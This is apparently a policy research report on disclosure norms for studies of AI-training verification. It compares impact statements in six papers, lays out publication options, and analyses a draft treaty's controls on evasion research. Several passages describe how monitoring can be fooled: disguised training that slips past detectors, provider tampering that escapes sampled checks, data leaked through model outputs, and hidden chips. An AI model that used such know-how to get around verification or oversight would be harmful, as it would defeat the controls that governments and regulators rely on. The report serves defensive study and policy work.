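Six verification papers dated between November 2025 and September 2026 show the range of current practice. Four are Scher's catalogue, MIRI's example agreement by Scher and colleagues, and two detector studies, one by Rahman and Tajdari and the other by Gargiulo and Kulp. The other two are engineering designs. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for customers to check that a cloud provider ran the language model they paid for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of a data centre that would take a cryptographic fingerprint of the data going in and out.

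| Paper | Impact statement | Material that might help an evader |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | Names misuse of the tools and help for evaders, and judges its effect on both small | Weaknesses of some mechanisms |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Gives only benefits | Code for the disguises |
| Baser and colleagues | Names a false sense of security and possible misuse of the attacks | Mathematical definitions of the attacks |
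| Gargiulo and Kulp | None in the main text | 680 recordings of disguised training |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* | None in the main text | Estimates of how much data could still leak out |
| Scher and colleagues | None in the main text, which does answer an objection about authoritarian misuse | Comments on which chip clusters are hard to find |

Two of the three impact statements mention that the work could help someone cheat, but neither estimates how much it could help. Six papers are too few to show how common each practice is, and three of them have at least one author at MIRI.

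Scher's paper appeared at the same workshop as Rahman and Tajdari's, and Scher and Rahman both work at MIRI. Yet Scher names both risks, while Rahman and Tajdari name neither, even though they released working code for disguising AI training and Scher mostly gives each mechanism just a paragraph. In their impact statement, Rahman and Tajdari say that governments are more likely to adopt monitoring that resists evasion and protects privacy, but they don't mention having made a choice about disclosure. In the main text, they twice invite readers to publish attacks on the detector. They evidently think that attacks make it stronger, and their retraining results partly support this.

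Baser and colleagues do mention their choice to publish. In their scheme, the provider commits to the intermediate results of a computation, and the customer later checks a sample of them. To test it, they defined attacks meant to change a model's answer without being detected by an earlier checking scheme called TOPLOC. TOPLOC caught about 83% of the attacks and the new scheme caught 96%. In their statement, they acknowledge that attackers could use these definitions too, but argue that open publication makes stronger defences possible. They also warn that people may trust a partial check too much, a risk missing from Scher's statement. Under a treaty, such misplaced trust could harm a government even if no one had misused a tool or read a paper.

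The same paper contains a better answer than that half-sentence. The customer can't check every part of the model, so the scheme includes a rule for choosing which parts to check. Baser and colleagues measured what happens when a dishonest provider knows the rule.

| How the customer chooses | Attacks that escape | Attacks that escape and change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most influential parts | 100% | 4% |
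| Half the time those, half the time at random | 35% | 5% |
| Always at random | 20% | 11% |

A provider who knows that the customer always checks the same parts can tamper with the others without being caught, though this rarely changes the answer. The customer can therefore publish the rule and still choose how much of each kind of cheating to tolerate. Authors who run a test like this measure part of the uplift that Scher had to judge informally.

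*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* has no impact statement in its main text but openly describes its own gaps. The prover could still hide information in the text that its models produce. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. By pretending that hardware had failed, the same cluster could leak only about a kilobit a day. Engineers can use these estimates to choose which leak to work on first, but so can an evader. However, nobody has built the device yet, and the paper suggests fixing the larger leak by making model outputs exactly reproducible. It also calls for specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the design.

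Gargiulo and Kulp go further. They print the exact thresholds of the rule that improved their detector and recommend that researchers look for disguises that keep more of the flexibility of ordinary training. Such a disguise would be more useful to a real evader than the ones Gargiulo and Kulp tested.

In a list of objections to their example agreement, Scher and colleagues concede the risk of misappropriation, in which governments abuse central control of chips, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, and they suggest multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Their reply is a case for having the agreement rather than none, and it doesn't cover whether publishing the details helps anyone evade it.

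Wasil and colleagues disclosed less in an older paper, giving one example of evasion for each of their ten verification methods. One example is enough to warn a negotiator that a method can fail, and it saves an evader much less work than a full list would.

### What conferences and advisory bodies ask for

The 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required an impact statement in every paper. Authors who saw nothing that needed special discussion could use a standard sentence saying so. The template included a warning that ethics reviewers would see this sentence if anyone referred the paper for ethics review.

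NeurIPS, the other leading conference in the field, introduced a compulsory statement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the next year. On the 2025 checklist, authors stated whether they had discussed both good and bad effects on society, and whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" if they gave a reason.

Neither process routinely tests a judgement like Scher's. Ethics reviewers see a paper only after a reviewer notices a problem, and an expert in machine learning may know little about what an evader already knows. Both conferences also let authors post their papers online before review, and nobody can make the contents secret again after that. Workshops set their own review rules.

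In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, issued six recommendations on responsible publication. It asked researchers to openly discuss the possible consequences of their work. It asked research leaders to consider those consequences early and commend staff who identified harmful ones, and conferences to review risk separately from scientific merit. Impact statements and ethics reviews put some of these recommendations into practice.

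The Partnership's 2023 guidance on foundation models doesn't replace this advice, because it is for developers deciding how to release a model. In 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed a committee that would come closer to replacing it, but authors are free to ignore that proposal. None of the three impact statements cites a publication policy.

### Five ways to handle a sensitive result

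An author can do more than publish everything or nothing.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | Who has to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Outsiders' ability to find errors, and equal access for rival governments | Evaders get everything too | The author |
| Delay until repair | Verifiers who rely on the flawed system, while they fix it | Others can't check the work or protect themselves in the meantime | The finder and the system's owner, with an agreed deadline |
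| Omission of operational detail | The settings and code that turn an idea into a working evasion | Others can't fully reproduce the result, and skilled readers may fill the gap | The author, preferably with an outside reader |
| Tiered access | The same details, while approved researchers can still check them | Money, delay, and the exclusion of some honest researchers | A trusted host with a committee to review requests |
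| Private reporting | The existence of the weakness as well as its details | The public learns nothing, and the recipient may ignore or exploit the report | A verifier or regulator that can receive reports and act on them |

Authors can combine these approaches. The team that tested DNA screening reported its findings privately, waited for repairs, published the general result and put the sensitive files under tiered access.

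Omission is the easiest protective option to adopt, because it needs no new institution. Authors can sensibly decide what to leave out by asking what each reader has to do. A negotiator needs to know that a detector misses more than half of one family of disguises, but doesn't need the code that produces them. An engineer does need the code or recordings, because detection rates aren't enough to train a detector. Rahman and Tajdari could have published the general kinds of disguise with their detection rates, and given the code only to people building detectors. But Gargiulo and Kulp might then have needed permission before testing the hardest disguise on a different sensor, and outsiders with no reputation in the field might never have got it.

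The benefit of delaying publication depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose a verifier is using a flawed detector, and an evader who hasn't heard of the flaw has a 2% chance of discovering it in any month. If a researcher publishes the flaw at once and the repair takes six months, an evader who reads the paper can exploit it for six months. If the researcher tells only the verifier, the evader can exploit it for about ten days on average, because the evader probably won't discover it before the repair. If the repair takes five years, the evader can exploit the flaw for about 25 months on average, even if the researcher tells only the verifier. These figures assume that nobody leaks the secret, which is much more plausible over six months than over five years.

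### A general catalogue

Suppose a researcher compiles 20 ways to verify limits on AI training, with a precedent and a known weakness for each. If no agreement uses any of them yet, full publication is the best choice, because there is no system to repair and nobody to receive a private report. Tiered access would cost money to protect facts that anyone can already find.

The researcher should still check whether any of the 20 weaknesses is a new discovery. If one is, the researcher should decide separately whether to publish it, because publishing the other 19 doesn't make it safer to disclose. An outside reader with security experience could do this check in an afternoon.

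The impact statement could then report in two or three sentences which weaknesses were new, what the author had left out and who else had reviewed the decision. In Scher's case, this would have given readers some reason to accept that the paper's counterfactual impact is small.

### A repairable flaw in a detector

Suppose a national regulator uses a detector on 50,000 rented chips, and a researcher finds a disguise that cuts the detector's detection rate from 95% to 20%. Engineers can retrain the detector within a month. The researcher should tell the regulator privately and set a deadline, perhaps 90 days. After the retraining, the researcher can publish the general kind of disguise and the detection rates before and after. The researcher can also give recordings to a host that passes them on to people who build detectors.

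If the regulator does nothing, the researcher should still publish the general result at the deadline, because legislators and honest companies are relying on a check that doesn't work. There is a good case for still withholding the code.

Other detectors may have the same flaw. The disguise that was hardest to catch from the chip's own readings was also the hardest to catch with Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe. The researcher may therefore have to warn several regulators and companies, any of which might leak the flaw. If ten recipients each have a 3% chance of leaking it before the deadline, the chance that at least one does is about one in four. A shorter deadline may be safer when many people have to know.

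None of this applies to a prototype such as Rahman and Tajdari's, because no regulator depends on it.

### A gap that nobody can repair

Finally, suppose a treaty is in force, and a researcher works out from public records that inspectors can't detect chips in one kind of building. No available sensor would help. If the researcher waited for a fix before publishing, they would wait indefinitely, and someone else could find the same records in the meantime.

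The researcher should report the gap to the inspectorate first, so that it can watch such buildings more closely. The public still needs to know roughly how many chips a violator could hide, because legislators have to decide whether the treaty is worth keeping. Publishing an estimate without naming the type of building would give legislators most of what they need, though a capable evader might guess the type.

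A measured limit can also help negotiators. Kimpson and colleagues found that the worst-case limit on computation hidden from a power meter fell from 1.16 to 0.34 times the machine's declared capacity if the verifier could also re-run the declared work and some further assumptions held. No software update will close this gap, because the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation. Governments can agree to give inspectors more access, but they are unlikely to accept such an intrusive measure unless someone shows them how little the meter achieves without it.

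The case for publishing the full finding is much stronger before negotiators sign the treaty than afterwards. If they learn of the building problem in time, they can require owners to register such buildings. A government planning to cheat could start filling one with chips in the meantime, but withholding the finding from negotiators would leave the gap in the treaty for years.

### Would studies of evasion need permission under a treaty?

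Authors currently make all these decisions. MIRI's example agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, would give some of them to an international body. Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or "undermine verification of compliance". A division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent Banned Research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it.

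This creates a problem for people who study verification, because working out how to fool a detector in a sense undermines verification, even if the purpose is to improve the detector. Article VIII doesn't state how to treat such work. Its four examples concern more capable training methods, training that escapes monitored facilities or compute thresholds, chip manufacturing, and chip design. Rahman and Tajdari's disguises are close to the second, though they hide training from a detector rather than get around a threshold. The MIRI researcher found the missing memory limit in this same agreement by studying and simulating training spread across many small sites. A strict official might have restricted that research, even though it led to a correction of the treaty.

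Scher's catalogue includes a mechanism for enforcing such a decision. High-risk organisations and researchers would submit the results of controlled research to the verification authorities before publication, and automated classifiers might do some of the checking. Scher notes that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly, for instance in open code repositories, and would have to stop doing so in high-risk areas. If the authorities classed evasion studies as controlled, researchers would in effect need permission to publish them.

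There are reasonable arguments for this. Once inspectors depend on a detector, a badly timed paper could help a real violator before engineers can respond. The treaty body would also give researchers somewhere to send private reports, which they don't have today. Its approval could protect them from prosecution and let them run more realistic tests on the real equipment. Review by several people would reduce the unilateralist's curse. The body would need such researchers, since Scher and colleagues want it to develop better verification methods and describe research on the subject as still in its infancy.

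However, evaders won't apply for permission. A government with a secret AI project could study the detector in its own laboratories while honest researchers waited for an answer. The reviewers would also belong to the organisation that such papers might embarrass. An automated classifier could easily confuse a paper on catching disguised training with one on disguising it, because both must describe the disguises.

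American controls on cryptography, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for restricting research, show how such a system can grow. Until 1996 the United States regulated cryptographic techniques as military equipment, which limited their development and use by private companies. The government has also placed secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patents over the decades. These controls covered defensive tools as well as tools for attack. A treaty body that restricted everything related to evasion could similarly hold back the research it needs to improve its detectors.

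Under the draft, each country would set up a secure way for researchers to report accidental discoveries to the division that classifies research. However, Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives that is relevant to compliance, without filtering it. If a report on a flawed detector counts as relevant, the two governments most able to exploit the flaw would both learn of it. Telling both is fairer than telling only one and would let each protect itself against the other, but it wouldn't keep the flaw from a government that wanted to cheat.

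The draft's whistleblower protections may not help the researcher either. They cover people who report violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and a flaw that nobody has yet exploited is not a violation or an activity.

Requiring notice would be better than requiring permission for most of this work. Researchers who used only public information would tell the treaty body before publishing. It would then have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to repair the flaw and ask them to remove particular details. A panel independent of the people who run the detectors would settle disagreements, and publication would go ahead unless the panel objected in time. Requiring permission would make sense for researchers who had used confidential inspection data, because they would know things an evader could not find elsewhere. The deadline would matter a great deal under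 this draft because, if Washington and Beijing received every report immediately, a longer period of secrecy would mainly keep the flaw from smaller countries, independent engineers and the public.
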